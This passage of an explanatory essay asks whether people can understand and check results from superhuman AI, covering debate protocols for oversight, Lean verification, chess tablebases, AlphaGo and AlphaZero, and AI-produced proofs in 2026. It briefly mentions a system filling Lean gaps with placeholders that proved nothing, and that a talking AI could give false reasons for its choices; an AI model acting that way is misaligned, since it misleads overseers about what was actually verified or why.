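The price is that some correct arguments also lose. If the number really were prime, Bob could give the same probabilities, and a doubt of 0.1% about each of 1,000 claims would be enough to sink Alice's argument. She needs an argument that survives small changes in the probabilities, and for some true claims she may not be able to find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that people should be suspicious of arguments that depend so precisely on many uncertain judgements. That is sensible for questions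 about policy, but a long mathematical proof in its usual form is just as delicate, because one false step can ruin it. (An earlier version of their own paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the present authors found and corrected.)

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol with stronger guarantees that hold in the worst case, not just on average. Debating honestly is also the best strategy in this protocol, whatever the opponent does. But a proof that an honest debater can win doesn't show that training will produce one, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing AI should centre on learning.

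### What does Lean certify?

In mathematics, people can leave the checking to a program. Lean, a proof assistant, reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Aaronson considers this a much stricter standard than journals normally require. A small core program does the final check, so people have to trust that program and the computer it runs on, but not the author of the proof.

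People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch worries less about bugs in Lean than about people stating a theorem incorrectly in Lean, so that it verifies a different theorem from the one they meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Lean will therefore accept a valid proof that two different natural numbers can have a difference of zero, which is false for ordinary subtraction.

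A theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof. AI models produced 17.4 million lines of Lean code when they proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Reading it all at one line a second would take a person about 200 days without a break. But a mathematician only has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on to know what Lean has certified.

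A proof in Lean often comes with a version in ordinary language, but Lean doesn't check that the two match. Gasarch mentions three critics who argue that the two versions don't match in a recent case. If they are right, people who followed the ordinary-language version might have followed an argument that Lean never checked.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result is important or why its author wanted it. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public project in which AI agents are trying to settle whether P = NP. After about 20 hours, Lean had checked 457 of their lemmas, or intermediate results, but Maier doesn't see this as a sign that they are closer to an answer.

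Checking a result gives people good grounds to trust it, but may not make the system that produced it any easier to understand. A superintelligence could prove many theorems in Lean, and people could accept them all without knowing how it found the proofs or why it chose those theorems. If it then recommended a drug, its record in mathematics would be evidence that it was clever, but Lean couldn't check the recommendation, because nobody can write "this drug is right for this patient" as a theorem.

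## What have people learned from machines that outplay them at games?

Since the 1970s, chess players have had endgame tablebases, which cover every possible position with only a few pieces left on the board. For each position, a tablebase gives the result of perfect play and the number of moves a win takes. These answers are certainly right, but they come without reasons. Other programs have since overtaken the best humans at full games of chess and Go. Board games are a narrow domain, but people have had longer experience with superhuman reasoning there than anywhere else.

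### Perfect play without reasons

To build a tablebase, a program starts with every position in which Black is already checkmated. It then works backwards, marking the positions from which White can reach one of these in a single move, then those where all of Black's moves lead to a marked position, and so on. When it can't mark any more, White can't force a win from the positions that are left. With a king and queen against a lone king, the symmetry of the board leaves 10 squares for the black king. There are at most 60 for the white king and 62 for the queen, which makes at most 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 positions. Each extra piece multiplies the number by about 60. The complete tables for seven pieces cover about 424 trillion positions.

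A beginner can follow this procedure, and it is the whole mechanism, but it doesn't help anyone understand the moves. According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), the longest forced win takes 115 moves with five pieces on the board, 262 with six and 549 with seven. People had speculated that eight pieces might allow one of more than 1,000 moves, but the longest that the physicist Marc Bourzutschky has found, among positions without pawns, is 584. (He stops counting when a capture or a promotion changes which pieces are on the board. By that count, a seven-piece win that he and a colleague found in 2006 takes 517 moves.)

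In the 262-move win, White has a rook and a knight against two knights, an ending players had believed was usually a draw. A chess writer who played through such wins thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. He compared the experience to having the meaning of life revealed in Estonian. The tablebase can show only that the alternatives to a given move win more slowly or don't win at all. There may be a plan behind the moves that nobody has spotted, or there may be no further reason for them.

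People have done better with simpler endings. A queen beats a rook, but the win is hard to find against perfect defence. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* describes how the young Peter Leko, who later played for the world championship, worked out a strategy in his head one night and beat the computer the next morning with flawless play.

The endgame of two bishops against a knight is harder. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that the player with the knight could draw from a certain defensive set-up. Tablebases later showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take 66 moves to capture the knight. At the Linares tournament in 1992, the grandmasters Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game that could lead to this ending. *A Database as a Second* reports that Timman prepared with published computer analysis and won, but that the databases had otherwise barely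 affected how grandmasters played.

John Nunn, an English grandmaster and mathematician, did the most to make the tables useful to people. Nunn (1993) describes looking for rules that hold widely but not always, and reducing simple positions to a form that a person might memorise. When exploring an ending, he paid special attention to mutual zugzwangs, positions in which each side would be better off if the other had to move. These are useful because a player who knows one can try to reach it with the opponent to move. In the 1990s Nunn published three books that covered more than 20 types of ending in this way.

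His rules have exceptions, so a player who follows them will sometimes make mistakes that the tablebase would not. Experts' own rules had exceptions too. Nunn (2013) checked a classic book on rook endings against the seven-piece tables and found that counter-intuitive ideas, of a kind even experts had overlooked, were relatively common.

### Move 37

On 10 March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that people still discuss. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. Lee had a white stone on the fourth line from the edge. With move 37, AlphaGo placed a black stone diagonally next to it, on the fifth line. Players had long avoided this because it lets White take a large strip of territory along the edge.

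Commentators suspected that AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *What was so great about move 37* recalls that Michael Redmond, a professional commenting on the game, automatically moved the stone on the demonstration board because he "knew" where it should be. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo a few months earlier, said he had never seen a human play such a move, and then decided it was beautiful.

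*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing Move 37. The estimate came from a network trained on human games to predict players' moves. AlphaGo's search combined these predictions with a second network's estimates of who was winning, so the program could choose a move that hardly any human would play. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value by playing against itself. Because that training involves chance, another copy of the program might never have explored such moves, and would then have played something else.

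Professionals can now partly explain the move. Black gives White secure territory near the edge in exchange for influence over the centre. Players already understood both sides of this exchange, but they had thought Black gave up too much. To see why the exchange was worthwhile in that position, a person would have to compare a great many continuations. When somebody in the LessWrong discussion asked whether understanding move 37 takes brute-force search, another participant replied, "brute? no, extensive, yes." So people can follow the reason for the move, but they rely partly on the program's evaluation to conclude that the exchange favours Black.

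Baker and Hui (2017) reported in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that players of all levels were trying out AlphaGo's ideas by April 2017. Ke Jie, the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a later version that year. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, he concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later that version lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which had started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself.

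### Did Go players understand or copy?

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how professional Go play changed after AlphaGo. The study used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. If KataGo's own choice would win 60% of the time and the player's move 57%, the player's move scored 100 − (60 − 57) = 97. The study measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that created a sequence not found in any earlier game.

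The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the gap almost disappeared. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 points per move could add up to about 18 points against an opponent who hadn't improved.

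The players seem to have done more than memorise the program's moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but when Shin and colleagues left these out, the rest showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 got better, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred move. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the records, as if they dated from just before AlphaGo. If the players had copied their new ideas from AI, many should no longer have counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

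These tests make it unlikely that memorisation explains everything, but players may still not have understood why the moves work. Someone can learn a rule of thumb from watching a program, such as invading the corner early, and apply it in new positions without knowing the reason for it. Some of the moves that differed from KataGo's first choice may also have been its second choice. *Hybrid social learning* suggests that players copied at least some moves, because human moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since such a program became publicly available in 2017.

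*Computers and chess masters* gives better evidence that the programs caused the improvement. In a natural experiment, Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, didn't improve significantly, while their peers outside did. The paper also reports that the gains levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

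People's gains levelled off long before they caught up. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts AlphaGo Zero's rating at 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. On the usual rating scale, a player that far behind should win about one game in 1,600. Players had learned enough to improve their openings, but not enough to predict the program's play and so match it.

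### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Nobody controlled what the Go players studied, so we can't tell from their improvement which ideas they learned. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Oxford tried to find particular ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and teach them to people.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. But a program can also have concepts that people don't. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy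 from its deeper ones.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack. Each layer of AlphaZero's network describes a position with a list of numbers, *z*. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, most of them zero, which combines those numbers into a single score, *v* · *z*. Before AlphaZero moves, its search compares many possible continuations. The researchers looked for weights that gave the chosen line (+) a higher score than a rejected line (−) after every move *t*:

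*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻.

Such a score might measure how active White's pieces are, for example, or something that has no name. (For concepts that AlphaZero was trying to avoid, they reversed the inequality.)

Most of the candidates were no use, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They had already restricted the search to positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. To test whether a concept was teachable, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept, training it on some of these positions and testing it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts were no easier to reconstruct from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.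 Those that passed were new compared with the grandmasters' games, though some grandmaster might have had the idea without ever using it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of chess, tried to learn chess concepts from AlphaZero. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's.

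All four improved. Their scores, which the study reports anonymously, rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster wanted to put White's bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, so that Black would attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakened the defences around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible exchange, and still have the better position. White would have been losing if the pawn had not advanced.

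A club player can follow this explanation, so humans can understand at least some of the reasons for AlphaZero's moves. But Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear exactly what this puzzle has in common with others that the method assigned to the same concept. The grandmasters may have learned to recognise something that neither they nor the researchers can put into words.

The researchers call the study a proof of concept, because four people are too few to establish much. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If the lessons had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, eight or more would be rises about 5% of the time. The second set of puzzles might also have been easier. Or the grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange moves, though Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players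 who are always looking for unusual ideas.

### Michie's human window

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a standard for what people should get from a machine that learns. A weak learner just gets better at its task as it sees more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better than if they had studied only the data. *Learning to Play* (2026) classes AlphaGo as weak by this standard because it won games without explaining anything.

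The AlphaZero study comes closer to the ultra-strong standard, but it lacks the comparison Michie asked for. Schut and colleagues checked that their artificial student learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, but they didn't run the same check with people. Grandmasters might have improved just as much by spending the time on random positions.

Michie had earlier described a "human window", which *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) explains as the range of programs with the right balance between memory and calculation for people to understand. For example, someone could memorize the products of all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, or they could work out 347 × 286 by adding 347 repeatedly, which takes hundreds of steps. Long multiplication falls inside the window because it needs only the times tables, nine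 small products and some addition. A tablebase is like the memorized list, and a program that searches every continuation is like the repeated addition. Nunn was looking for chess methods that, like long multiplication, fall between the two.

Stephen Muggleton, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues have tested Michie's ideas on people. They use inductive logic programming, in which a program learns rules from examples and writes them in logic, such as "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of somebody who is a parent of Y". In a 2018 experiment, people couldn't reliably work out a relational concept like this from examples alone, but they could apply the machine's definition to new cases. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning.

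A readable rule can also make people perform worse. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) studied people who were given rules that a machine had learned for simple two-player games. They did significantly better than people who learned by themselves when the rules fell within what the researchers call a "cognitive window", and significantly worse when the rules fell outside it. The researchers suggest that an explanation does harm when a learner has to search through more possibilities than working memory can manage.

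Until recently, people had to turn the machine's logic into readable sentences by hand. Language models can now write these explanations automatically, but *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that the explanations were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for choosing which example to examine next. An explanation can be fluent without helping a learner, and researchers would miss this if they only asked people whether they liked it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that in science, too, researchers should judge an explanation by whether people can use it correctly.

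### Beyond the board

Chess and Go make a machine's ideas unusually easy to test. Both players know the goal, and the rules limit their moves. A grandmaster who doubts a queen sacrifice by AlphaZero can set up the position and play it out against a computer in a few minutes. If a superintelligence proposed an economic policy, people might wait years for the results and then disagree about whether they were good.

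The machine and the student also start with a shared vocabulary. AlphaZero's plans may be strange, but they consist of moves by pieces that every chess player knows. Schut and colleagues could therefore teach with examples alone, but they expect that other fields may need a new language for what machines know. Students in those fields would be in a worse position than the grandmasters were, because they would have to learn new basic terms before they could see what a plan consists of.

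In other respects, games are a harder test than a conversation with a superintelligence would be. AlphaZero can't answer a question in words. The grandmasters couldn't try their own moves against it during the lesson, though Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this in future. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) notes that Michie's classification, too, covers only messages from the machine to the person. A system that can talk could find out what its student had misunderstood and try a different example. It could also give false reasons for its choices, which a tablebase can't do because it gives no reasons.

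## Can mathematicians and scientists follow what AI systems discover?

A chess player can test a machine's move by playing it out on a board, but mathematicians need a proof to be sure of a theorem. Until the 1970s, checking a proof usually meant following it, so people who were sure of a theorem generally had some idea why it was true. This changed in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours.

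### The four-colour dispute

The plan of Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem is easy to follow. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. It can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, you could remove that country, colour the rest with four colours, and put the country back in a colour that none of its neighbours has. Appel and Haken drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then ruled out every arrangement on the list, which took more than a thousand hours.

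The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem changed what counts as a proof. Mathematicians can go through a traditional proof from beginning to end, but nobody could do that with the computer's part of this one, so anyone who accepted the theorem was relying on something like an experiment. In 2005 Georges Gonthier checked the whole argument with a proof assistant, which made an error very unlikely but gave nobody a new insight into maps.

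The mathematician William Thurston wrote in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) that the controversy arose because people wanted to understand the theorem as well as know it was true, and had little to do with doubts about the result. He saw the aim of mathematics as advancing human understanding, and proofs as only one way to do that. He knew from experience that a correct proof could fail to help people understand. Early in his career he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but wrote them up in a form that few people could absorb. Within a few years many researchers had left the subject because they heard that he was solving its remaining problems.

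### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model produced a proof that mathematicians could understand much faster. The problem is to place *n* points in a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős, who raised the question in 1946, used a square grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², there are 16 ways to take a step of length √65 between grid points: (1, 8), (8, 1), (4, 7) and (7, 4), where each number can be positive or negative. If you shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, every point far enough from the edge has 16 others at distance 1. If you use √1,105 instead, each has 32.

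Bigger grids allow longer steps with more directions, but the number of directions grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He thought that, for large enough *n*, the number of pairs would always be less than *n* raised to the power 1.01, or to any other fixed power above 1.

The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs of points exactly 1 apart exceeds the number of points raised to some fixed power above 1. It replaced the whole numbers with larger number systems, which give grids in many dimensions where a huge number of steps have length exactly 1 in every coordinate. Each coordinate is a complex number, which is a point in a plane, so keeping only one coordinate flattens the grid into the plane, where those steps still have length 1.

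*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, gives a simplified proof. It takes about four pages, though it relies on theorems from the 1960s. The model's proof controlled many prime numbers at once, but Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians involved, noticed after reading it that one prime was enough. Thomas Bloom, who had listed the problem among his top ten Erdős problems on 16 April, was helping to explain the solution five weeks later.

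The mathematicians could follow why the proof works, but they couldn't explain all of the model's choices. It built its number systems in a slightly more awkward way than it needed to, and the only clue to the reason is a line in its chain of thought about "nuisances" in the simpler method.

Bloom also asked whether the proof had taught people anything new about the problem, and answered with "a moderated yes". The proof showed that deep number theory is more useful for studying arrangements of points than anyone had suspected. But it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, and he expected some colleagues to be disappointed.

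In this case, people's understanding of the proof was more complete than the computer checks of it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the proof with 14,831 lines and mentions another with about 33,000, and both assume two older theorems without proving them. Park's *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) reports that another automated attempt failed because Lean's library lacked the necessary number theory. The system filled the gaps with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing.

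### The Jacobian conjecture

The next famous result was short enough to fit in a social media post. Consider a map that turns three numbers into three others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volumes near each point. If the determinant is never zero, nearby points always go to different places, so the map can be undone locally. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, said that it could then be undone everywhere. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable. In one form, it sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

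(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends (0, 0, −¼), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−¼, 0, 0), so the result alone doesn't show which point it came from. Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm this in a few minutes. By the next day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had checked the counterexample with a proof assistant (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

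These calculations don't explain why such a map exists. Two days after the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao set out to explain this in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He notes that more than a thousand unwanted terms in the determinant have to cancel, which makes the formula look like "a massive miracle".

His explanation starts with multiplying polynomials. If you multiply *t* − 1 by (*t* − 2)(*t* − 3), you get the same cubic as when you multiply *t* − 2 by (*t* − 1)(*t* − 3), or *t* − 3 by (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2). So the map that takes a linear and a quadratic polynomial to their product usually sends three different pairs to the same place. But suppose you know that the root of the linear factor was close to 1. If somebody changes the cubic slightly, you can still tell which of its three roots belongs to the linear factor, and so recover both factors.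 This map can be undone locally but not globally, which is just what a counterexample needs. (The two factors mustn't share a root, and a further condition fixes their scale.)

The remaining difficulty is to show that the pairs of polynomials form ordinary three-dimensional space, up to a polynomial change of coordinates. Tao found by calculation that they do, if you keep only the pairs whose product satisfies a certain equation, but he admitted that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. About a month later, in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, van Dobben de Bruyn (2026) proved, without using AI, a general theorem about when similar spaces are ordinary space. The theorem explains the counterexample without depending on a choice of coordinates.

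Other people soon extended the result. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) constructs counterexamples in every dimension above two, using a geometric explanation from 23 July in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gets essentially the same map by starting from *x* + *x*²*y* and adding *x*³*z*, which its author considered the simplest natural generalisation. So within about two months, a mathematician had described how a person might have found the counterexample.

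### Different stages of digestion

Results about fluids took longer to become readable. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations for a perfectly smooth flow can lead to infinite speeds in a finite time. In September Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster showed that this can happen for several fluid equations if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They had used AI heavily and spent weeks rewriting its arguments. Tao (2026) learned some of the main ideas from Buckmaster by phone. The solution consists of ever finer ripples. At each stage, the larger ripples make the smaller ones grow exponentially, until the smaller ones dominate and start to amplify even finer ones.

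On 20 November, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed three newer results from most to least "digested". People can read the first, a proof for a fluid without friction or any outside force. The second is a proof for a fluid with friction, and its strategy is broadly clear. It computes an approximate solution, then proves that an exact one lies close to it, but somebody still has to write it up properly. The third, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, exists only in Lean.

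OpenAI also has its own solution for fluids with friction, in a written version and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two versions don't correspond, according to the summary of their paper in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Two other results of late 2026 seem relatively easy for people to follow. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns how many fewer times a quantum computer must read random data than an ordinary computer to answer a yes-or-no question about it. A startup's AI system proved the conjecture in early November, and Aaronson wrote that month that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude about infinite-dimensional spaces. It settles the invariant subspace problem by constructing an operation that maps no closed subspace of such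 a space into itself, apart from the trivial ones. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers have confirmed the argument and it has passed computer checks. It is too early to know what other mathematicians will learn from it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge and Claude's proof of it has 17 million lines of Lean, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in 175,187 files, and no comments. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how volunteers checked the proof within two days using several independent programs. The Lean community then announced that it had "full confidence" in the proof.

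No one can yet explain the proof from beginning to end. Alpöge says he hasn't mastered large parts of it. He and Claude drafted a version in ordinary prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. Reading it at ten pages a day would take 68 years. By comparison, the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long proof by about a hundred mathematicians, takes up more than 10,000 pages.

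Alpöge traces the argument to Stepanov's method, which proved a similar statement for equations in clock-style arithmetic. The method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeated ones. If you can build a polynomial of degree 1,000 with a tenfold zero at every solution of an equation, the equation has at most 100 solutions. For ordinary whole numbers, it wasn't clear what could replace a tenfold zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a long chain of "theta lifts", which carry functions from one system of symmetries to another.

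Alpöge also chose much of the search's direction. He guided it from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). As Tao pointed out, this gives other mathematicians somebody to question.

For now, the proof is opaque in practice. But unlike a chess tablebase, the Lean files contain an argument, with intermediate theorems that mathematicians can study separately. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the proof massively. Aaronson thinks extracting its ideas will take years.

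Humans also write proofs that others struggle to read. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that was meant to prove a general form of the same hypothesis. Torres recounts that another expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

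### Are hard problems hard to understand once solved?

The Jacobian conjecture was open for 87 years and the unit distance problem for 80, but experts could explain the solutions within days or weeks. So the time people spend trying to solve a problem is a poor predictor of how long they will need to understand its solution.

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians who explained the unit distance proof, suggests a reason. His research group measures the difficulty of finding a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest useful hint is *k* bits long, and the expert then needs a time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

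2ᵏ + *t*.

An expert without the hint could find it by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities, or about a million for a 20-bit hint. So a proof can be very hard to find because *k* is large, even if *t* is small enough that anyone with the hint could finish it in an afternoon. The trick for factoring 8,051 is a small example, because the only hint needed is to look for a difference of two squares.

For the unit distance problem, Gowers thought the first hint would be "look for a counterexample". This hint takes one bit to state, but it gave more information than that because almost everybody believed Erdős's conjecture. A second hint would be to generalise the square grid, and a third to try number systems of increasing size. He guessed the whole list would be fairly short. Bloom similarly thought people had missed the answer because finding it required somebody who doubted the conjecture, was willing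 to spend a long time on an unpromising construction, and knew the right part of number theory.

People who are given a solution don't have to search for it, but they still have to read the argument and understand how it fits together. This is quick for the Jacobian counterexample but may take years for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof of the four-colour theorem has a simple plan, and only the checking takes long.

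Proofs are not always harder to understand than counterexamples. Gowers was relieved when he learned that the OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. But experts have already understood the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, and a counterexample can be as unreadable as any proof if nobody knows why it works.

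Gowers wondered whether AI systems were good only at problems that can be solved with a short list of hints, but he bet that they would soon solve others that people couldn't dismiss as easier than expected. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came six months later. Even if much of the proof turns out to be unnecessary, a few hints seem unlikely to have been enough to find it.

### Chips and gravitational waves

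Engineers can use a design without an explanation if it works when they test it. In 2024 Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton published a method in which AI designs parts of wireless chips. It produces irregular patterns of metal that look almost random, instead of the regular shapes engineers normally use. Sengupta said that humans can't really understand these shapes, but that the shapes can perform better.

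Engineers know the physics completely, because Maxwell's equations determine how radio waves move through any pattern of metal. They can simulate a pattern and then measure the finished chip. But they can't explain why one pattern works better than another, and there may be no short explanation. Nobody seems to have published a general one.

Researchers did eventually explain a computer-generated design for a gravitational-wave detector, which measures tiny changes in distance using laser light. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used an optimisation program to search for better arrangements of mirrors and lasers, and published the results in 2025. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first designs were incomprehensible, with none of the symmetry a human designer would want. Even after tidying one up, the researchers needed months to understand what it was doing. It sent the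 light round an extra three-kilometre ring before measuring it. This reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried in a detector.

The physicists could recognise a familiar idea in the detector, much as the mathematicians recognised the old theorems in the unit distance proof. If the program had used an unknown principle, the physicists would have had to discover it themselves, because an optimisation program can't answer questions about its designs.

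### Will understanding fall behind?

Two essays from 2026 warn that people will increasingly rely on results they don't understand. Park, who writes about American research funding, distinguishes proofs from understanding, which is "a capacity" to use them. Machines may produce the proofs, but people acquire that capacity through years of training, and a country that stops training mathematicians can't quickly get it back. Park reports that Harvard has cut its doctoral intake by more than half, and that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year.

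The unit distance problem supports this argument. People understood the proof quickly because some of them already knew the number theory it used. Park similarly argues that the researchers who studied the small network that added numbers by rotation could decode it only because they recognised the trigonometry.

Park also wants AI systems to state the claims behind important decisions in a form that machines can check. The Riemann proof meets this requirement, but nobody can explain it. Formal checking would catch many mistakes, but it wouldn't preserve the understanding Park worries about losing. Park partly accepts this, noting that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question, and wants trained people to examine both the premises and the question.

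Jeannot (2026), a computer scientist, focuses more on science. *The Industrialization of Research* compares research to a craft that is turning into factory work, with scientists supervising a process that none of them fully understands. AI systems might produce theories that predict experiments accurately but that no human can understand. People would then lose the ability to spot errors in a theory or tell where it stops working, and might need AI to explain theories as well as generate them.

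But needing AI for an explanation isn't as bad as having no explanation. According to van Dobben de Bruyn, AI also produced the first geometric account of the Jacobian counterexample, a day after Alpöge's post. Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot while writing his own account. People can now follow the explanation and improve on it. None of the cases here tests Jeannot's main fear, a theory of nature that predicts well but makes sense to no one. The chips come closest, but their designers understand the underlying physics.

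A related worry is that people will stop working on a problem before learning much from it. In early September Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to the fluid problem might "contaminate" it as a source of further advances. Something similar happened to foliations after Thurston's theorems. The Jacobian counterexample has so far had the opposite effect. In *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture*, de Bondt (2026) says it revived interest in several related conjectures.

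*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving mathematicians academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as they traditionally get credit for solving an open problem. At present, someone who spends a year making another person's proof understandable may get little credit for it. Giving credit would encourage people to do this work, which the Riemann proof now needs.

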